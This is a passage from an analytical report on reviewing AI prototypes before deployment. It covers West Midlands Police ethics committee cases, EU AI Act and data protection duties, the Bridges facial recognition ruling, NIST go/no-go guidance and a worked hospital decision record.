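The committee considered eight projects by video call on 1 July 2020. The minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) give its advice on each:

| Project | Purpose | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community tensions | Predict violence from reports of local tension | None needed | The lab had already dropped it |
| Knife crime | Forecast where knife crime will occur over four weeks | E | No analysis of bias yet; unclear police response |
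| Violence | Do the same for violence more generally | E | The same |
| County lines | Map gangs that exploit people to deal drugs along transport routes | C | Risk of treating exploited children as criminals |
| Mental health | Predict demand from mental health incidents | E | Vague aims and sensitive data |
| Modern slavery | Find networks of victims and offenders | B | Too little involvement of groups that support victims |
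| Most Serious Violence | Identify people likely to commit serious violence | D | No clear benefit or safeguards, despite repeated requests |
| Organised exploitation | Identify exploiters and the people they exploit | C | Unclear use in practice |

The lab dropped the community-tensions model because reports of tension stayed fairly stable while violence rose. Its data scientists found no link strong enough to predict anything with meaningful accuracy. The committee praised them for dropping the project, but the project had failed technically, so the decision did not test whether the force would abandon a model that worked.

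Members had harder questions about the two forecasts. The lab's data scientist acknowledged that knife crime had clustered in and around the city centres for about 20 years, so the model would be most useful if it found less obvious places. Members asked whether police would use the forecasts to justify searching people without individual suspicion, and worried about stigmatising communities. They asked for the data to be checked for bias and for an explanation of what officers would do in the areas identified.

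The lab could not yet have answered every question about the violence forecast. West Midlands Police's *Predicting Violence Briefing* (2020) explained that the lab would decide the details of the method only after exploring the data. The county-lines project had not started, so there was no prototype to review.

Members were also short of time. The meeting was scheduled for two and a half hours with a ten-minute break, which left about 17 minutes per project, including the private discussion. The committee recommended that the lab focus on fewer projects and evaluate them before moving on to similar ones.

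### The Most Serious Violence model

The Most Serious Violence model came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led for several forces with funding from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The model scored people already in police records on their risk of committing their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) states that the team ran the model as a proof of concept between September 2018 and April 2019. By the time the ethics committee reviewed it in November 2019, the developers considered it nearly ready for operational use.

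The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Minutes and Advice* (2019) gives the model's precision as 54%, so if police had acted on a list of 100 people it flagged, 46 would not have gone on to commit the predicted offence. The National Data Analytics Solution's *NDAS An overview* (2019), the slides for the same meeting, gives 73%, which is close to the figure the developers later gave for West Yorkshire.

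Almost every member thought 54% was very low. The committee also had no legal advice on the model and no data protection assessment specific to it. It voted unanimously for option E and asked for evidence that the model would improve on officers' own judgement.

The developers' representative defended the figure by pointing out that only about 1,300 of the 2.4 million people in the data, or 0.05%, had committed such an offence. A precision of 54% is about 1,000 times that base rate. Members had good reason to worry about the 46 people, but a result this good for such a rare event should also have made somebody suspect a mistake. In the minutes, nobody asks whether the result was too good to be true. The contractor's quality review, by somebody outside the project, had not reported a mistake either.

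In March 2020, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that its team had found a coding error in the definition of the training data while preparing the model for use. The team could not predict first offences with a gun or knife "with any degree of precision" from the data it had. It was already trying other versions of the question.

One member called the error a "stark reminder" of the risk to people whom police might have targeted for no good reason. According to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Responses and Advice* (2020), another asked why the team was moving on before working out why the model had failed. The committee chose option E again.

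The version it rejected in July was therefore a different model. The National Data Analytics Solution (2020) no longer required the offence to be a person's first or to involve a weapon, which made the offence much easier to predict. The developers now proposed combining the model's list with lists that police forces already made, and tested this on past data from a programme to prevent knife crime.

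That programme would have selected 65 people, 24 of whom (37%) committed serious violence within two years. The model also picked out 29 of the 65, and 13 of those 29 (45%) did so, compared with 11 of the other 36 (31%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points, so chance could easily explain it. Concentrating on the 29 would also have missed 11 of the 24 offenders. The developers called these results preliminary and did not think the model was ready to use, but gave the committee little reason to believe that it helped.

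The order of events affects how much credit the committee deserves. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, write that the project did not proceed, partly because of the committee's concerns, and that the coding error came to light later. But the papers from March 2020 show that the developers had reported the error more than three months before the committee advised rejection.

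The committee withheld its approval in November 2019, while the error was still in the model. This may have prevented an early launch. But the developers found the error during their normal preparations, so they might well have caught it in time anyway.

The word "reject" also overstates how clearly the project ended. In a paper for a meeting in November 2021, the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) described the model as paused because it included predictive analytics. It proposed a separate tool that analysed past violence without forecasting anything. That tool still labelled the top 10% of individuals involved in violent crime "High Harm". A further category covered people whom police had never suspected of violence but who had been suspects or offenders in other crimes and were directly connected to somebody recently involved in violence. Reviewers who object to a prediction should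 therefore check whether its replacement could lead officers to visit the same people.

### What the 2024 evaluation found

Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the lab or the police, and ten representatives of community groups. They also read the committee's papers and examined two of the lab's tools. Marion Oswald, the lead author, has chaired the committee since it began, and another of the researchers is a member. Colleagues without a direct link to the committee analysed the interviews with its members and the lab. This reduces but does not remove the conflict of interest, because one of the two researchers on the committee took a substantial part in writing the report.

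The evaluation gives some specific examples of the committee's influence, mostly on a model that estimates whether known offenders will move on to more harmful crimes. The committee asked whether any of the model's inputs could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The lab tried to predict ethnicity from those inputs and, according to one of its staff, proved that this was impossible. That claim is too strong, because a better attempt might succeed, and the evaluation gives no figures for the test. A test for proxies also doesn't show whether the model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another.

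The lab also removed records of stops and searches in which officers found nothing. A police representative said this did not make the model less accurate. The change is good evidence of influence because the briefing papers confirm it.

The evidence for another example is weaker. A committee member recalled that the committee had persuaded the lab to leave out people who were only suspects, but the papers suggest that the original model did not include suspects either. The lab later proposed adding data on suspects, and it was still discussing this with the committee in 2024.

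The committee's attention to errors was uneven. In April 2019, the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee praised the lab's efforts to avoid false positives in the same offender model (*Ethics Committee Minutes*, 2019). By 2021–22 the model's precision had fallen to 38%, well below the 54% that members had found unacceptable in the violence model. The minutes contain no comment on the fall.

Members could easily have missed the problem, because the model's overall accuracy was 92%. It correctly identified 75% of the people who moved on to high-harm crime and 93% of those who didn't. These figures imply that about 5% of offenders moved on to high-harm crime. Out of 1,000 offenders, the model would correctly flag about 41 and wrongly flag about 66. A committee that asks for these counts can notice the problem without a statistician.

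Members complained repeatedly that they didn't know how police would use the tools. In July 2021 they recorded that it was "really hard" to judge a model's ethical impact without this information. One of the lab's staff replied that the lab had no control over operational use, and a police representative thought operational officers were better placed to answer such questions. That is a good reason to require an operational officer at every review, but the lab should also know the intended use, because it affects which errors matter most.

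People also disagreed about how much influence the committee had. One member said that it improved "almost everything we've considered", while another thought the lab often made revisions that missed the point. A police representative complained instead that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for permission they did not need from the committee. An advisory committee can evidently delay a project if people treat its advice as a decision.

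Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because no public document records whether the force followed the advice on each project. Several members said that approved projects rarely came back for review. Oswald and colleagues recommended that the force keep such a record and agree in advance what would trigger another review of a live project.

### The committee's present form

The committee has since become the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its 2024/25 annual report covers chatbots, video analysis and other policing tools, and describes updated terms of reference that strengthen its independence. The panel still only advises. It also has close ties to the commissioner's office, whose chief executive joined the panel in June 2024, according to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024).

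According to the annual report, after panel members raised concerns about a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a person, and a redesign let them bypass the bot. Because a model for predicting high-harm crime after stalking might produce many false positives and false negatives, the panel also asked to see it again once it was further developed.

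But the report doesn't list the panel's advice on every project or what the force did about it, so the main gap in the public record remains. It also cites the 2024 evaluation as praise for the panel without mentioning that the panel's own chair led the evaluation.

### Do staff feel free to criticise?

Even an independent committee depends on staff to tell it about problems. Some practitioners in the study behind Microsoft's checklist feared that speaking up would harm their careers, so staff may raise only the concerns their manager will welcome if the manager is present at the review.

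The West Midlands interviews suggest that an outside committee can help data scientists push back on poorly thought-out requests without making the disagreement personal. One member of the lab's staff said that when colleagues bring such a request, they reply that they are not prepared to put it to the committee in those terms.

The same person said that meetings could feel "quite adversarial" but accepted this as part of the committee's purpose. A police representative was less happy and thought the committee had lost sight of its role. Some friction is normal in a serious review, but if staff come to dread the meetings, they may show the committee as little as possible.

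This is weak evidence on whether staff speak freely, because the study included only six people from the lab and the police, and the commissioner's office helped recruit participants. Nobody measured how many employees had kept a concern to themselves. The hospital could make it easier for staff to speak freely by letting reviewers talk to a developer without the project manager present, and by naming someone outside the team to whom staff can report problems confidentially.

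### How affected people take part

The committee's terms of reference provide for four members who live in the West Midlands and need no special expertise, but the committee has struggled to recruit a diverse membership. Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten community representatives who worked on issues such as race, disability, mental health and youth justice. Most had never heard of the committee, and one interviewee would have been surprised to learn that anybody had read its minutes online.

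Some had sat on other panels that they found tokenistic, and one objected that public bodies expect people to do this work for free. Several worried that they knew too little about AI to contribute. Committee members and lab staff disagreed, because they wanted to hear about experiences that the specialists lacked.

Organisations can also mistake informing people for involving them. In March 2020 the committee recommended an advisory group of charities and other experts for the modern-slavery model. The developers instead contacted anti-slavery networks and planned to brief them and ask for feedback. In July, committee members objected that briefing organisations was not the same as involving them in the design. Even people with real influence can be limited to changing details, as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients was.

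The hospital could ask patients who have missed appointments the checklist's question about whether the project should exist, and pay them for their time. It also needs to present its results so that patients can question them. The West Midlands committee asked developers to explain models using counts of people. For its test, the hospital would say that out of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 162, of whom 93 came to their appointments, and failed to flag 46 who did not come.

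## What does the law require before an application exists?

The law is binding on an organisation, unlike the advice of an advisory committee. Most rules written specifically for AI apply only once people use a system. But data protection law can apply much earlier, sometimes before a team trains its first model, and so can the equality duty on British public bodies.

### What the EU's AI Act exempts

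The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, welfare benefits and policing. Others are part of products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably be high-risk, because it helped a public body assess people's benefit applications. The missed-appointment model probably would not be, unless the hospital used it to decide who could get care.

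The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), covers systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. This wouldn't cover the hospital's model, which is meant for its clinics. Article 2(8) is more useful to a proof-of-concept team because it exempts research, testing and development before a system is "placed on the market or put into service". Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

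"Putting into service" includes an organisation's own use of a system it built, so a hospital isn't exempt from the Act just because it never sells its model.

### Where the exemption ends

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Running a model on last year's appointments looks like laboratory work. A silent run on this week's appointments, in which nobody acts on the output, is harder to classify because the definition doesn't specify whether the output must be used. A team planning a silent run of a high-risk system should ask the regulator first.

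A pilot of a high-risk system is clearly real-world testing. The main conditions, most of them in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, are these:

- The developer sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The developer registers the test, which can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
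- People give informed consent before they take part (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*). The developer must tell them how to ask for a prediction or decision to be reversed or disregarded, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.
- Under *Article 60*, they can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask for the deletion of their data. The authority can inspect the test unannounced.

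Consent would have been a problem for Amsterdam's pilot, because people who need welfare benefits may not feel free to refuse. The authority's approval doesn't replace any ethics review that EU or national law requires, and nobody may test a practice that the Act prohibits.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, the testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duties for finished high-risk systems were due to start on the same day for Annex III uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them nine days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

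As a result, until December 2027, an organisation that tests a hiring model under Article 60 has more obligations under the Act than one that simply launches it. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, so a developer could argue that Article 60 does not yet apply to any system. It would be safer to follow the testing rules now.

Systems already in service when the new duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. But developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

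### Training data and bias checks

Article 10 sets the standard for data in high-risk systems. Developers must document where the data came from, the original purpose of any personal data, how people labelled it, and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. These duties don't apply to a prototype, but a team that ignores them may have to collect its data again before launch.

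Checking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category, like data on health and sexual orientation. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved the permission to use such data for bias checks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. They also extended it from developers of high-risk systems to developers and users of AI in general, but don't require the newly covered groups to run the checks.

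A team may use this permission only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The team must limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions affect how a review works. The hospital could not send patients' ethnicity to an outside auditor under this permission, but it could run the auditor's code itself and return totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. It also could not keep the ethnicity data indefinitely to repeat the test on later versions, so it should save the code and the group totals.

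It is less clear whether a prototype team can rely on Article 4a, since Article 2(8) exempts its work from the Act. The preamble to the amendments suggests that the team can, because it describes the permission as a way for developers to prepare for the later duties. The hospital's lawyers should settle this before the team accesses the ethnicity column.

### Who must assess fundamental rights

Article 27 gives this job to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, they must describe how they will use it, who could be affected, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance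 authority.

This duty also starts on 2 December 2027. The amended text lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of a data protection assessment instead of writing them again.

The first use of a system may come long after the decision to develop it. A city could legally spend two years building a welfare model and only then assess whether it threatens anyone's rights. A rough version of the assessment at the proof-of-concept stage would take little extra work, since the harm table already covers much of it.

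### Data protection can catch a prototype

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for prototypes. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Training a model on identifiable records counts as processing, so the duty can arise before the first training run.

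European data protection authorities listed nine signs of high risk in guidelines from 2017, and a project with two usually needs an assessment. The missed-appointment model has at least four. It scores people, uses health data, does so on a large scale, and includes patients who may be vulnerable. The hospital cannot avoid the duty by removing names if it can still match a record to a patient.

If the assessment shows a high risk that the hospital can't reduce, the hospital must consult the regulator before starting. British law has similar rules, including a separate one for the police.

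### The South Wales facial recognition trial

The most useful court case on AI trials is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged a police trial of live facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019, the force used cameras at about 50 events to compare passing faces with watchlists, typically of 400 to 800 people. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police.

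When the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two images, and other officers could then stop or arrest the person. Because of those consequences, this was a pilot rather than an offline proof of concept, although the force called it a trial. In one day on a Cardiff shopping street, the software produced ten possible matches. Eight were correct, and two led to arrests.

Bridges relied partly on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns process, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was.

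The lower court had ruled for the police because nobody had given them a specific reason to suspect the software. The Court of Appeal thought this put the cart before the horse, since the duty exists so that authorities don't overlook such problems. It also rejected the force's other defences:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| An officer checks every match | People also make mistakes in identifying faces, and the check did not tell the force whether the software was biased |
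| An officer found no bias in the alerts | He did not know the sex or ethnicity of everyone scanned |
| The supplier said its training data was balanced | The supplier would not release the details, and the force could not delegate its duty |
| This was only a trial | The duty is the same in a trial, and learning about possible bias may matter even more then |

The officer's figures covered 290 alerts. The software was wrong in 82% of the 102 alerts for women and 66% of the 188 for men, but two people on the watchlists accounted for many of the false alerts for women. These percentages are false discovery rates, so they don't show how likely the software was to flag an innocent woman who walked past.

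To compare its false positive rates for men and women, the force needed to know how many of each it had scanned. Suppose the cameras scanned 60,000 men and 40,000 women. The 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women would then give both groups a false positive rate of about 0.21%. If the cameras had scanned 80,000 men and 20,000 women instead, the rates would be about 0.16% for men and 0.42% for women.

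The force could not recover these numbers because it deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect people's privacy. That was a good safeguard, but it meant the force had to test for bias another way, such as with volunteers. Britain's National Physical Laboratory later did this with a newer version of the software, so the test was feasible.

The court accepted that the duty "does not require the impossible", but it does require an authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it doesn't yet know. South Wales Police had never tried to check for bias, either itself or through an independent body. The Law Gazette reported that the breach existed before and during both deployments Bridges complained about, and was continuing.

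The force had also carried out a data protection impact assessment, but the court found it deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the trial respected the right to privacy. The rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

Private companies generally don't have this equality duty, and the case did not involve an offline prototype. But the court repeated that an authority must fulfil the duty before and while it considers a policy. A public hospital in England should therefore have evidence on group errors before it decides to run a pilot, and the proof of concept is the obvious time to collect it. The ruling also matters to teams that use a pretrained model, because a public authority must still check the model even if the supplier keeps its details secret.

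### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. The departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a project's risks and safeguards and assigns an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside peer review and a human making the final decision.

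The directive requires the assessment before a system goes into production and exempts systems in test environments. Under the official instructions, departments should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers still describe the system they built.

A proof of concept falls between these two points. A department would benefit from updating its answers then, because it can replace early guesses about errors with measurements. Departments must publish the final results, so outsiders can more easily notice answers that are too optimistic. The directive would not require a provincial hospital to do any of this.

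### Disparate impact in the United States

American law calls indirect discrimination disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest possible priority to enforcing rules against it. That December, the Justice Department removed the ban on disparate impact from the civil rights rules for its grant recipients, which include many police forces. In 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the four-fifths guidelines.

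Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, and an executive order or a legal opinion cannot remove it. Job applicants can still sue a company over a biased hiring model, although they can expect little help from the federal government.

Patients are in a weaker position. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. If a scheduling model keeps patients waiting because of indirect racial bias, they may have no remedy under those rules unless federal agencies enforce them.

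State laws fill part of the gap. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The law does not require testing at the prototype stage, but an employer that skips it may not discover discrimination until it is sued.

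### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

International standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 as guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and what to record about the data, the model and foreseeable misuse. An organisation that works in several countries can use it to build one assessment process, then add each country's legal requirements.

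The standard is voluntary and contains recommendations, not requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. They can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the related standard for managing AI. Following the recommendations doesn't prove compliance with any of the laws above, but the standard is more detailed than most of them about what to do before launch.

### Duties by stage

| Rule | Offline prototype | Live pilot | Product |
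|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Exempt | Approved plan, registration, consent and a time limit, since 2 August 2026 | Data and bias duties from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I); some deployers assess fundamental rights before first use |
| EU and UK data protection law | Impact assessment before processing, if high risk is likely | The same, updated for the pilot | The same, updated when the risk changes |
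| UK equality duty, public authorities | Reasonable enquiries about bias before deciding on a pilot | Applies in full, as in *Bridges* | Continues for as long as the authority uses the system |
| Canada's directive, federal departments | Exempt in a test environment, but the instructions call for an assessment at the start of design | Final assessment first, if the pilot makes or supports real decisions | Final assessment published, then kept up to date |
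| US Title VII and Illinois law, employers | No general duty to test | Liability for discriminatory effects on real applicants or staff; notice in Illinois | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

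## How does the review become a decision to go ahead or stop?

Even when a prototype is lawful, someone has to decide whether to turn it into an application. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* treats this as a choice between proceeding and not proceeding. That is too coarse for an ethical finding, because a team told "not yet" needs to know whether to collect more data, try another method or give up.

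| Outcome | What happens next | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The team develops the application for the use that reviewers assessed | The evidence meets every limit that reviewers set in advance |
| Go on conditions | The team starts development but must complete named tasks by a fixed point | The remaining risks are small or easy to control |
| Pause | Work stops until a particular piece of evidence arrives | The model may be good enough, but the test was too weak to tell |
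| Return to research | The team works on the method, away from any application | The model performs badly, and a better method is plausible |
| Stop | The team ends the project and deletes any data and models it has no right to keep | No realistic improvement would make the use acceptable |

The decision should apply to a specific use of a model, because the same model can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. A pause is easier to announce than a stop, and the West Midlands developers later described their violence model as paused after the ethics committee had advised rejecting it. If nobody can say what evidence a paused project still needs, the reviewers haven't really made a decision.

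### Go or no-go in the NIST framework

*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance on AI risk, puts this decision at two points. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the purpose, setting and likely effects), measure (test the system) and manage (act on the results). After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Under "manage", it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether the work should proceed.

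A proof-of-concept review best suits the later decision, because the team has test results by then. A team that skipped the earlier decision has to make both decisions at once.

NIST's *Map*, part of a companion playbook, advises an organisation to set a maximum level of risk above which it will not deploy the system. The organisation can listen to stakeholders, but its decision should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests. If the risks are too hard to work out, it may consider a "no-go" for that reason alone. Reviewers who have had to write "unknown" in most rows of a harm table can therefore consider stopping the project without proving that the harm will occur.

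NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, within the law and the norms of its field, so two hospitals could follow the guidance carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same prototype. For unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring, NIST recommends halting development and deployment "until risks can be sufficiently managed". That is closer to a pause than a stop, and it gives little guidance when reviewers object to the prototype's purpose.

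The guidance may also change. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) carries a notice that it is being revised. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The go/no-go provisions do not depend on those references, so they may well remain.

### What more engineering cannot fix

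Reviewers can check whether more engineering could help by imagining that the model made no mistakes and seeing which objections remain. The gap in error rates between the hospital's two ethnic groups would disappear, so better data or a better method might reduce it. But a perfect model would not satisfy people who think its purpose is illegitimate, such as the Amsterdam welfare recipients who objected to running an algorithm on every applicant.

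Reviewers also need to ask how accurate a model could get. If the hospital knew exactly who would miss their visit, double-booking would make nobody wait. But people miss appointments because a child falls ill or a bus breaks down, and nobody can predict those events from appointment records. If only perfect prediction would resolve an objection, better engineering can't resolve it in practice.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that a whole class of systems has problems of this kind. They mean systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The missed-appointment model is one. They describe seven flaws, listed here with examples from Wang and colleagues and an assessment of the hospital's position:

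| Flaw | Example | Could the hospital fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make them more likely to reoffend | Partly, by testing whether the intervention helps |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | A health programme used patients' costs to stand for their needs | Mostly, if the "missed appointment" labels are accurate |
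| The training data does not match the place of use | Some courts had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in a risk tool's training data | Mostly, by training on its own patients and retesting |
| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A sepsis tool performed much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed | No |
| Performance differs between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of a similar one | Unclear until it has more data |
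| People cannot contest the result | Dutch parents had no recourse when incorrect data led to fraud accusations | Yes, but it takes staff time |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | A proposed kidney transplant score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | Probably, since there is little to gain from gaming a reminder call |

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight especially consequential systems. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that each one's developer should have to justify it.

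Wang and colleagues argue strongly for moving the burden of proof, but they go too far in claiming that technical fixes cannot avoid any of the seven flaws. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients has much less mismatch between the training data and the people assessed than a court that buys a national tool. They also chose eight high-stakes systems, so their results apply less to lower-stakes ones. They do want more justification when the consequences are severe, when people have little choice, and when the system hands out burdens instead of opportunities. By these standards, double-booking needs much stronger justification than a reminder call.

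An outcome that nobody can measure is also a reason to stop, unless the team can find a better target. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) describes a project to find fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuse. The team could not measure the abuse itself. It could have used a list of vessels known for illegal fishing as a substitute, but illegal fishing is a different offence. The team abandoned the project while still defining the problem, before spending money on a model.

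### Rules that make a decision hold

Reviewers should write down the measure, the limit and the sample size before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the hospital could find a gap of 6 percentage points in false positive rates and then set the limit at 7.

The limit should apply to the confidence interval, because the measured gap depends too much on chance. If the hospital only required a measured gap below 5 points, a test of its present size would pass a model with a true gap of 6 points about 40% of the time and fail a model with no gap about 17% of the time. The hospital should instead require the whole 90% confidence interval, the usual one for an equivalence test, to lie between −5 and +5 points, although a model will then almost never pass if the test is small.

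Reviewers also need something to compare the model with. NIST recommends a human baseline and lists "viable non-AI alternative systems" among the things to consider. People often skip this comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many American state leaders move on to how they will use AI before deciding whether to use it.

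A non-AI option needs the same scrutiny as the model. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for some scarce resources, and the hospital could similarly choose at random which slots to double-book. If it chose 162 patients out of 1,000, as many as the model flagged, about 16% of attending patients in each group would share a slot, compared with 16% in group B and 10% in group A under the model. The lottery would close the gap by making more of group A wait, without helping group B. It would also fill about 19 empty slots, compared with 69 under the model. Its main advantage is that the same patients would not have to share a slot at every visit.

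A specific person has to make the decision. NIST describes the choice of whether AI is an appropriate tool as the joint responsibility of everyone involved, which leaves no one in particular accountable for it. NIST also wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, which is more useful, but an executive who commissioned the prototype may want it to succeed. The decision-maker should be senior enough to stop the project and should not be its sponsor.

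Anyone who disagrees with the decision should be able to record their reasons. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey warned that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first" and the work continued. A written dissent might not have changed the client's decision, but it would have let later reviewers check whether the warning came true.

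Finally, the record should specify what would trigger another review, even when the decision is to stop. Chappidi and Singh found that abandoned systems often come back. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Practitioners in the survey thought their organisations might revive projects if they had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth", neither of which would answer an ethical objection. The record should name the evidence that would justify reopening the project. A pause should also have an end date, after which it becomes a stop.

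### The hospital's decision record

The hospital can fit its decision on one page. The numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prototype | Missed-appointment model, version 1, tested on 1,000 patients |
| Decision-maker | Medical director. The clinic manager, who asked for the model, gave evidence but did not take part in the decision |
| Limits set before the test | Double-booking: 90% confidence interval for the gap in false positive rates within 5 points either way. Reminder calls: the model must find more missed visits than a simple rule, with the same number of calls |
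| Results | The model flagged 162 patients, of whom 69 missed their visit and 93 came. It wrongly flagged 10% of attending patients in group A and 16% in group B (interval for the gap: −1 to 13 points). It found 60% of missed visits in each group |
| Alternatives | At present everybody gets a text and nobody shares a slot. Calling the 162 patients with the most past absences would have reached 45 of those who missed their visit |
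| Decision on double-booking | Pause. No double-booking on this evidence, not even in a pilot |
| Decision on reminder calls | Go on conditions. Everybody still gets the text, callers give no details until they know who is speaking, and only booking staff see the scores |
| More data required | Double-booking: a test on about 4,500 patients, a check of the labels against check-in logs, and simulated waiting times by group. Calls: a pilot that calls a random half of flagged patients |
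| Dissent | The patient representative would stop double-booking for good, because any realistic model will make some patients wait |
| Next review | Before the pilot of the calls, and after any change of model, clinic or use. If the data on double-booking has not arrived within 12 months, the pause becomes a stop |

With the current mix of patients, a test on 4,500 patients would include about 340 attending patients from group B. That gives an 80% chance of meeting the limit if the true rate is 10% in both groups. If the true gap is 6 points, more data will probably confirm the problem, and the hospital should be ready to accept that result.

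The evidence on reminder calls is also thin. Few patients in group B missed their visit, so the difference between the groups in the share of missed visits the model found has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The hospital can accept this uncertainty because patients the model overlooks still get a text, as they do now.

The pilot has to call a random half of the flagged patients because a correct prediction doesn't show that a call will help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, but the hospital's problem is getting patients to their appointments. A patient with no transport may miss the visit however often the hospital calls. If the calls make no difference to attendance, the hospital does not need the model.

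### Why organisations abandon AI projects

Chappidi and Singh provide the most direct evidence on how often ethics stops a project. They reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and grouped the reasons for abandoning an AI system, or never building it, into six categories. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

One set of cases came from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, and Chappidi and Singh found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. The other set came from an online survey of 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned projects. A single case could involve several reasons for abandonment.

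| Category | Examples | Database cases (91) | Survey cases (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misuse | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees or campaigners | 48 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 38 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Poor data, unreliable labels, weak performance | 26 | 11 |
| Resource constraints | Cost, time, lack of expertise | 4 | 6 |
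| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no support from leaders | 3 | 8 |

Some of these counts differ between parts of the paper. For example, the count for organisational dynamics in the database is 3 in the text but 10 in a summary table. The counts for ethical concerns are the same throughout.

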